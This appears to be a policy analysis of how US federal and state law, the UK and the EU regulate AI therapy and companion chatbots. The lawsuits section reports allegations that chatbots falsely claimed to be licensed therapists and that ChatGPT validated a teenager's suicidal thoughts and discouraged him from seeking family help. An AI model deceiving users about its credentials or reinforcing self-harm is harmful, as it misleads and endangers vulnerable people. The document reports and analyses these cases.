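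One panel member asked how to stop a company that puts a "human in the loop" from hiring too few clinicians. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI uses licensed counsellors, answered that rules should require enough professionals for the number of users and hold licence holders accountable. The staffing requirement is the better proposal, because a counsellor responsible for 5,000 users may have no say over staffing. The company should therefore bear most of the responsibility.

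### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, in any area of medicine. It asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October. The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, notes that key guidance on AI devices came years after a similar paper in 2019, so formal rules may take a long time.

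The FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the first scale runs from information that doesn't direct the user, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action.

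A therapy chatbot is hard to place on the first scale. Moodmend produces only text and doesn't prescribe drugs or order tests, so it could be classed as a source of information. But the conversation is the treatment, which makes it look more like an action. Innolitics, which advises device makers, classes Limbic's phone therapy for Medicare patients as supervised action and rates its consequences as limited. It thinks the consequences might be rated as moderate if the service did not exclude its riskiest patients.

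The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluating devices before sale, similar to how doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). This makes sense for a chatbot, because nobody can test every possible conversation. But unlike a doctor who has passed an exam, a chatbot that has passed can change overnight if the company replaces its model.

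The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, as Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had objected to this idea in November. He said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. He also feared that companies would use an authorisation to protect themselves when patients sought compensation.

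Products that patients use directly, such as therapy chatbots, may need tighter controls because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise an error. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) highlights this as a main point. Companies that develop language models could also voluntarily give the FDA information about their models, which device makers could then cite with permission. The device maker would still have to evaluate its finished product.

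The FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). One disagreement is over how broadly the rules should apply. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Its members include device makers and AI developers, who would benefit from narrower rules. Patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, according to MedTech Dive.

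The paper doesn't resolve that disagreement. Covington points out that the paper gives developers no help in determining whether their software is a device, which is the first thing they need to know.

### How the TEMPO pilot works

TEMPO lets a few companies offer devices to patients before the FDA has authorised them. It covers only care under ACCESS, the Medicare programme that pays for results. The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) and the agency's later answers to questions describe these steps:

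1. A US-based manufacturer sends the FDA a statement of interest. It describes the device, the patients it is for and the requirements it wants the FDA not to enforce.
2. The FDA asks some applicants for more. This can include safety data, reasons to expect a benefit, a plan to reduce risks, performance goals and a timetable for seeking authorisation.
3. The FDA selects up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. It agrees with each one on the conditions.
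4. The manufacturer offers the device through ACCESS only. It collects data on how patients do and shares them with the FDA. It may also report every six months or so on harms, new risks and progress.
5. The manufacturer uses the data to apply for ordinary authorisation. Taking part doesn't guarantee a favourable decision, and the FDA may ask for more evidence.

The device must accompany outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and it must not have the potential to put patients at serious risk. The FDA may choose not to enforce substantial requirements, including authorisation before sale, the rules for studies of unapproved devices, and its own rules on informed consent and ethics committees. CMS still requires patients' consent, which gives them some protection.

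The standard of evidence is also lower at the start. The FDA ordinarily requires a "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, but for TEMPO it asks for data showing that the device is adequately safe and for a reasonable expectation that it *could* benefit patients.

By August 2026 the FDA had admitted four companies to its TEMPO pilot, two of them in mental health, MedTech Dive reports. Limbic was admitted with Unpacked, its generative AI phone service, and SonderMind with a smartphone app for adults with depression or anxiety who are already having therapy or taking medication. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, the pilot accepts any US entity that has a federal tax number and keeps its device records at a registered American facility.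 MedTech Dive describes Limbic as based in London, so it presumably applied through an American company.

The pilot will produce data on many more patients than most trials, but the data may not answer the advisory committee's main questions. The committee wanted few exclusions, but Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, and SonderMind excludes people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or PTSD. The FDA also doesn't require each manufacturer to have a control group. Some patients would improve without a chatbot, as Therabot's waitlist group did, so an improvement among Limbic's patients would be weak evidence that the calls worked.

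### The same products in Britain and the EU

British and EU law also start from the maker's stated purpose, so they divide the three products in much the same way:

| Product | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moodmend | Device that needs FDA authorisation | Device; may need outside certification | Device; probably needs outside certification and counts as high-risk AI |
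| Evenday | Usually no review | Probably not a device | Probably not a device, but must disclose that it is AI |
| Askall | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device, but must disclose that it is AI |

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, whether software counts as a device depends on what it does as well as what its maker says it is for. A page of static advice about depression may not be a device, while a program that tailors treatment to the user probably is. The MHRA has said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be.

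The UK classifies medical devices by risk. In class I, the lowest, the maker can usually declare that the product meets the rules itself. From class IIa upwards, an outside body has to check. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic's product was the first mental health AI certified in class IIa in the UK. Certification doesn't show that a product works better than the alternatives, and NICE still found the evidence for Limbic's intake chatbot limited.

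EU law could be much stricter with Moodmend. Under official EU guidance, therapy software is in class IIa if a specialist uses its results to choose the treatment. Software that makes its own diagnosis and uses it to adapt a patient's depression treatment is in class III, the highest. A company could therefore lower its product's class by having a clinician make the decision.

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI medical device that needs an outside check counts as high-risk, so its maker must also manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

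Parts of the Act apply whatever a product is for. Evenday and Askall would both have to tell users that they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm. These rules protect users of products that device law doesn't cover, but they don't require anyone to show that a chatbot helps users or handles a crisis well.

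### Should actual use count?

Most Americans who use AI for support use general-purpose chatbots, which device law mostly does not cover. Some critics therefore want regulators to consider how people use a product as well as what its maker says about it. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because many teenagers and young adults already rely on them for mental health support. TechInformed similarly distinguishes products "used like care" from those "used like content".

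The current test also rewards careful wording. If Moodmend's maker replaces "treats major depression" on its website with "supports your wellbeing", it can avoid years of trials while its users get the same conversations. This puts a competitor that pays for the trials at a disadvantage.

The main difficulty with actual use is that the maker doesn't control it. People also write about depression in notebooks and type their symptoms into search engines, and few would call either a medical device. Regulators would need a threshold, and a simple one could give strange results. Suppose a chatbot became a device when 10% of its users relied on it for a mental disorder. An app with 200 such users out of 1,000 would need review, but a chatbot with 10 million out of a billion (1%) would not.

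Counting actual use could also discourage safety work. If Askall's maker studied how many of its users were depressed and trained the model to respond to them better, it would create evidence that it knew about this use and designed for it. A cautious lawyer might advise the company not to study this use, or the company might block all conversations about depression, which would leave many people with nobody to talk to.

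A more workable option is for the FDA to make fuller use of its existing test. Design and distribution already count as evidence of intent, so the agency could act against an app that is built like a depression treatment but sold as wellness, such as Moodmend under a wellness label, without treating every chatbot as a device. The test could also cover products presented as licensed therapists. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, researchers who spoke at the November meeting, urged the FDA to address these products. It is less clear what should happen when the company doesn't present its product as a licensed therapist but the model generates that claim in a conversation.

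That option would still not cover Askall or protect most of the people who use AI for support. To protect them, lawmakers would have to impose some duties on the provider of any chatbot that people confide in, such as testing how it responds to suicidal users. Device law is poorly suited to this because it regulates a product either fully or hardly at all.

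## Who may offer or advertise AI therapy

At least seven US states restrict AI therapy, but few of their laws clearly apply when ChatGPT answers someone in distress. Most of the laws control who may offer a service as therapy, what companies may claim, or how therapists may use AI. Most also extend an older rule that nobody may practise psychotherapy without a licence, whereas the FDA's device rules depend on what a product is meant to treat.

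### What counts as a ban

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) names Illinois, Pennsylvania, Florida and Nevada as states that have begun to develop laws on AI in therapy. Only Illinois and Nevada are on both lists. The board may have counted bills as well as laws.

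The word "ban" also hides large differences. Tennessee is on Ruder's list, although its law restricts advertising. It is more useful to sort the laws by what they control:

- **Who may provide therapy:** Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont reserve it for licensed professionals. Colorado and Maine have similar laws.
- **Products and claims:** Nevada restricts both what companies may build and what they may claim.
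- **Advertising:** Tennessee restricts how companies promote AI.
- **Treatment of users:** Utah permits mental health chatbots but sets rules on disclosure and data.

### States that reserve therapy for licensed professionals

The best-known of these laws is Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 4 August 2025. Under the act, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" is so broad that, on its own, it could cover a meditation class.

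The act does not apply to religious counselling, peer support from people with experience of mental illness, or self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It makes no exception for FDA-authorised products.

Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work, such as billing, and for "supplementary support", such as writing session notes. If they record or transcribe a session for this purpose, they need the client's written consent, and accepting an app's general terms of use doesn't count. They may not let AI do any of the following:

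- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate with clients therapeutically
- produce a treatment plan that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. Lawmakers may have wanted to exempt psychiatrists from the limits on AI, but a literal reading would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy, which lawmakers can't have intended.

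The Illinois law also has no exemption for clinical research. This could make it hard to run a trial like Therabot's in the state, because the software in that trial talked directly to people with depression. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposes a limited exemption.

Rhode Island's law uses almost the same wording for its main prohibition (bill text, Rhode Island General Assembly). It took effect on 22 June 2026, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's briefing *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The law also applies the same confidentiality standards to AI tools in mental health care as to a therapist's other records.

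*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises the laws in Maine and Colorado. Maine has prohibited AI from providing therapy since 29 July 2026. Anyone who offers AI therapy there without a licensed professional commits an unfair trade practice, so the issue falls under consumer protection as well as licensing. Colorado's law, in force since 12 August, prohibits AI therapy chatbots and limits how psychologists, counsellors and other therapists use AI.

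### Nevada's limits on products and claims

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has separate rules for companies, clinicians and schools.

A company may not state or imply that its AI can provide professional mental health care, call it a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist, or knowingly program it to make such claims. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. A company therefore may not offer a product built to treat depression, even with a disclaimer. Self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care are exempt from these limits on companies, as are administrative tools for clinicians.

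Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and managing notes, and they must check the accuracy of any billing information or session notes that AI produces. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker, although those staff may use it under a state policy. To give students a chatbot like Alongside, a school would probably need to show that the chatbot supported the counsellor's work rather than replacing it.

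The law also requires the state to publish advice on how to use AI when seeking help for a mental health condition, so lawmakers evidently expected Nevadans to keep consulting chatbots after the ban.

### Utah's rules for chatbots on the market

Utah lets companies sell mental health chatbots but regulates how those companies deal with users. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) covers generative AI that the supplier presents as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. According to the National Law Review, the law excludes tools that only deliver scripted content, such as guided meditations, and tools that only connect people with a human therapist.

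Under the Utah Legislature's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), the chatbot must make clear that it is AI, not a human, before a person first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. Someone who uses it every day might see the notice only once.

Utah's data rules matter more, because HIPAA doesn't cover most of what people tell chatbots. A supplier may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or their messages, so it couldn't sell an advertiser a list of users who have panic attacks. Mondaq's *Utah enacts AI amendments targeted at mental health chatbots and generative AI* explains that the law allows some sharing, for example when a health care provider requests the information and the user consents. The ban covers giving or selling data to third parties, so it doesn't by itself stop a company from training its own model on users' messages.

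A company may legally advertise inside a chatbot conversation if it discloses the advertising, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. A chatbot could recommend a sleep supplement to a man who has just said he can't sleep, if it labels the recommendation as an advertisement.

The law also gives suppliers a presumption in their favour if they adopt and follow a suitable safety policy, but the other side can overcome it with evidence.

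| State | What the law prohibits | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty per violation | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy that a licensed professional doesn't conduct | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials | $10,000 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada | Claiming that AI provides professional care, or offering AI built to provide it | Self-help products, administrative tools | $15,000 for companies; professional discipline for clinicians | State health division; licensing boards for clinicians |
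| Utah | Failing to disclose that a chatbot is AI, or selling users' health data | Scripted tools, referral tools | $2,500 | Division of Consumer Protection |

### When a general-purpose chatbot answers a distressed user

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that his wife has left and he can't stop crying. ChatGPT replies with sympathy and suggests a breathing exercise.

ChatGPT can probably offer emotional support legally in Illinois. The state's act lists "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" as therapeutic communication, but only in a clinical or professional setting, and it uses the term in its rules for licensed professionals. A regulator could still argue that ChatGPT is a service that improves mental health. OpenAI could answer that it provides a general assistant and doesn't purport to offer therapy. That defense would be weaker if OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a way to treat anxiety.

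Nevada's product ban probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT either, since nobody programmed it specifically to provide mental health care. The state's limits on claims do apply to general-purpose chatbots, so OpenAI could not market ChatGPT in Nevada as a counsellor. It is less clear what happens if the model calls itself a therapist during a conversation, because the state would have to show that the company knowingly caused this.

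Nevada's wording also gives companies an awkward incentive to let their chatbots improvise, because a chatbot trained to follow CBT closely is more likely to count as "specifically programmed."

Utah's law could cover ChatGPT under its reasonable-person test, even if OpenAI never mentions therapy. Millions of Americans use chatbots for emotional support, so a person could reasonably believe that ChatGPT can help someone manage anxiety. If the law applied, OpenAI would have to make the disclosures Utah requires and could not sell users' messages. A law that covers only advertising, like Tennessee's, wouldn't affect ChatGPT's replies.

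### When a therapist assigns an AI practice tool

Suppose a licensed therapist asks a client with social anxiety to rehearse conversations with a chatbot between sessions. The therapist chose the tool, explained its limits and will discuss the results with the client next week.

This is much closer to what the American Psychological Association recommends than the midnight conversation is, but it is more likely to be illegal. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, which includes providing "therapeutic strategies". The client's consent doesn't make this legal, because the consent rule covers AI used with recorded or transcribed sessions. The chatbot is part of a treatment the therapist is providing professionally, though she might argue that the client's living room isn't a clinical or professional setting.

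Nevada's rule for clinicians is stricter still, since it prohibits using AI "in connection with" care given directly to a patient, except for administrative work. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers tells members that they can't delegate therapy or diagnosis to AI but can use AI tools to assist with these tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the law's wording, and a therapist who followed the advice would risk her licence.

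In Utah, the therapist can assign the tool, and the supplier can send her the client's practice sessions if she asks for them and the client agrees.

No law in Illinois or Nevada stops the same client from rehearsing with ChatGPT on her own, without her therapist's advice. These laws restrict AI use most when a trained person is supervising it. They may make little difference to her symptoms, because her therapist can still assign a CBT workbook, which reduced symptoms as much as Limbic's AI app did in the company's trial. But if clients prefer chatbots and use them anyway, it would be better for their therapists to know.

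### California's vetoed bill

California nearly adopted a version of the Illinois law. Senate Bill 903, by Senator Steve Padilla, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, and the Senate approved the final version 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it rarely does.

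GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the final text of the bill, which would have prohibited anyone from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. The bill would also have barred AI from making therapeutic decisions, producing a diagnosis or detecting emotions in psychotherapy and intake unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. AI could have talked to clients therapeutically without that approval if the FDA had authorised it for the purpose and it complied with HIPAA. No generative product is known to have such authorisation, so for now this exception would have had no practical effect.

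The most detailed rules covered intake. They would have allowed an AI system to ask a patient the nine PHQ-9 questions, add up her score and send it to a therapist. The system would have needed a professional's approval to decide, based on a score of 16, that she needed an appointment that week. If she described serious problems, it could still have suggested that she talk to a professional about therapy.

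According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, Newsom objected to the breadth of these restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited further work on protecting professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements. His objection has some merit, because clinicians who had to approve each routine decision would save less time with tools such as the intake chatbot that NHS services have used to gather symptom scores and book shorter appointments for simpler cases. But it concerns screening, so it is a weaker reason to reject the ban on advertising companion chatbots as therapy.

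Organisations' positions on the bill followed their interests fairly closely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) lists associations of family therapists and psychologists and a healthcare workers' union among the bill's sponsors. Opponents included the technology group TechNet and the state's chamber of commerce, but also its hospital and medical associations, so clinicians were divided.

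Despite the veto, California still has rules on how AI systems present themselves. Since January 2026, a law called AB 489 has prohibited them from using professional titles or implying that a licensed person is providing the care. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and licensing boards can ask a court to stop the violations.

Newsom also signed AB 1979. According to Bihorac, it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care, bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed people, and places health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law.

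The restriction on reserved work could achieve part of what SB 903 was meant to do, since California already requires a licence to practise psychotherapy. It would clearly apply to a clinic that replaced its therapists with a chatbot. Whether it would apply to a clinic that gives patients a chatbot for exercises between sessions is less clear, and would depend on whether the exercises count as therapy or homework.

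AB 1979 may also protect privacy more than SB 903 would have. SB 903, which was vetoed, would have barred companies from selling therapy data or training models on it only where this was "inconsistent with any applicable law", which mostly repeats duties companies already have.

### Crisis and disclosure duties for companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots can apply to products that aren't described as therapy. California's SB 243 requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to follow safety rules when users show signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. From January 2027, Rhode Island will require operators to have a self-harm protocol and to remind users repeatedly that they are talking to AI. Nixon Peabody reports that operators must also file annual reports with the state's attorney general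 from July 2027.

California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This describes Replika well and could also describe ChatGPT, which remembers users and talks to many of them about their lives, although the definition has exceptions.

These duties probably help the man who writes at midnight more than a licensing law does, because they apply to the conversation he is having. Their benefit is still modest. Most people who confide in ChatGPT already know it is software, so a reminder adds little. A crisis protocol helps only if the chatbot recognises the danger, and many still ask too few questions to do so reliably.

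### Enforcement and lawsuits

State agencies must find violations before they can penalise them, and people who like their chatbot have little reason to complain. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reported only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the past year. Its examples all concerned therapists: one used AI to write notes after a client had refused, one accidentally pasted a client's personal details into an AI system, and one used AI to guide a session. A licensing board is well placed to handle such cases because it already has power over the therapist.

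Chatbots are harder for boards to handle. The board pointed out that if a chatbot offers therapy without claiming a particular profession, the responsible regulator could be the medical board, the psychology board, the nursing board or the board itself. SB 903's final text would have let the head of the state's consumer affairs department decide which board was responsible.

Pennsylvania has taken action against Character.AI. Cases against such platforms are complicated because a character's claim to be a licensed therapist could come from the user who wrote the character, the model that produces its words or the company that runs the service.

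Fines in Illinois and Nevada go to the state. A family that has suffered harm has to sue, usually under general laws on negligence or defective products. The California Assembly committee describes three such lawsuits:

- The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense use of Character.AI, alleged that a chatbot had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999.
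- The parents of an autistic boy in Texas alleged that he became violent and lost 20 pounds after using Character.AI. One of the characters he talked to was a fictional psychologist, which suggested that his childhood had been "robbed" from him.
- The family of Adam Raine, who was 16, alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

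Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Setzer case, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused his death. The Raine case was still pending in July 2026. The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and they can't show how often chatbots cause harm.

The Setzer and Raine cases show that whether a law applies depends on what it regulates. A rule against claiming to be a licensed therapist, like Nevada's or California's, fits the allegation in the Setzer case. It would not have covered the conversations in the Raine case, where the complaint is about what ChatGPT told a boy in danger, not about any title it used. A duty to respond to users in crisis fits that case better.

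California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, lets a child or their parents sue the company if the child suffers actual harm from a violation of the law's companion chatbot rules. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that none of the other bills it reviewed gave individuals this right. Adults can't sue under SB 1119 over harm to themselves, but SB 243 already lets anyone injured by a violation of its own rules sue the company.

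### Federal moves to override state laws

The federal government, by contrast, has been moving away from AI regulation. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met him in Washington in late September 2026 to endorse an approach that favours industry self-regulation over government oversight.

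An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to pass a law overriding it, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Laws that reserve therapy for licensed people may be relatively safe from challenge, because states have long had the power to license professionals and these laws apply to unlicensed humans as well as software. Nevada's ban on AI products is more vulnerable because it singles out AI.

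Medicare payments could also conflict with Illinois law. Under the ACCESS programme, Medicare pays for Limbic's phone therapy, in which AI conducts the calls and licensed clinicians supervise. Illinois forbids licensed professionals to let AI communicate with clients in this way, and the FDA's decision not to enforce its own requirements doesn't change state law. Unless federal law overrides the Illinois act, the state could impose a fine for a call that Medicare pays for.

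### Do bans protect people?

The case for bans starts from why therapists are licensed. A person in distress can't easily judge whether a therapist is competent, so the state checks training in advance and can remove those who do harm. In a 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the American Psychological Association argued that the same rules should apply to chatbots that present themselves as psychologists. If a therapist encourages a patient's delusion, the patient knows whom to hold responsible, but Padilla argues that AI doesn't have the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional.

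This is a strong argument against false claims. Hardly anyone benefits from false claims that software holds a licence, and banning them takes away no useful service. The argument for banning AI therapy itself is weaker, because it depends on what people would use instead.

The main objection is that bans take help away from people who have no alternative. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. The evidence doesn't fully support that description, since trials have found only modest short-term benefits and most products haven't been tested in a trial. But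 even a modest benefit is worth having for someone on a long waiting list.

Supporters also have mixed motives. The Illinois law's stated aims included "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025). Protecting jobs is a legitimate political goal, but it gives patients no reason to want the law.

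Bans may also push people towards products with fewer safeguards. Most AI mental health support seems to come from general-purpose chatbots, which a ban on therapy products would not cover. Many people already have one on their phones, so it would be the easiest replacement for a banned app. In safety tests, the therapy chatbot Ash gave far fewer harmful replies than GPT-5.2. If that difference held in ordinary use, a ban that led someone to switch from Ash to GPT-5.2 would make them less safe. But a ban would probably help someone who switched to a therapist or had been using a badly made app.

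There is no good evidence yet on which of these happens more often. Researchers could compare Illinois with similar states that have no ban by asking people in each, before and after the law, whether they use a therapy app, a general-purpose chatbot, a human professional or nothing. They would need large samples because so few people use therapy apps. A fall in app downloads would show that the law had removed products from the market, but not what their users did instead.
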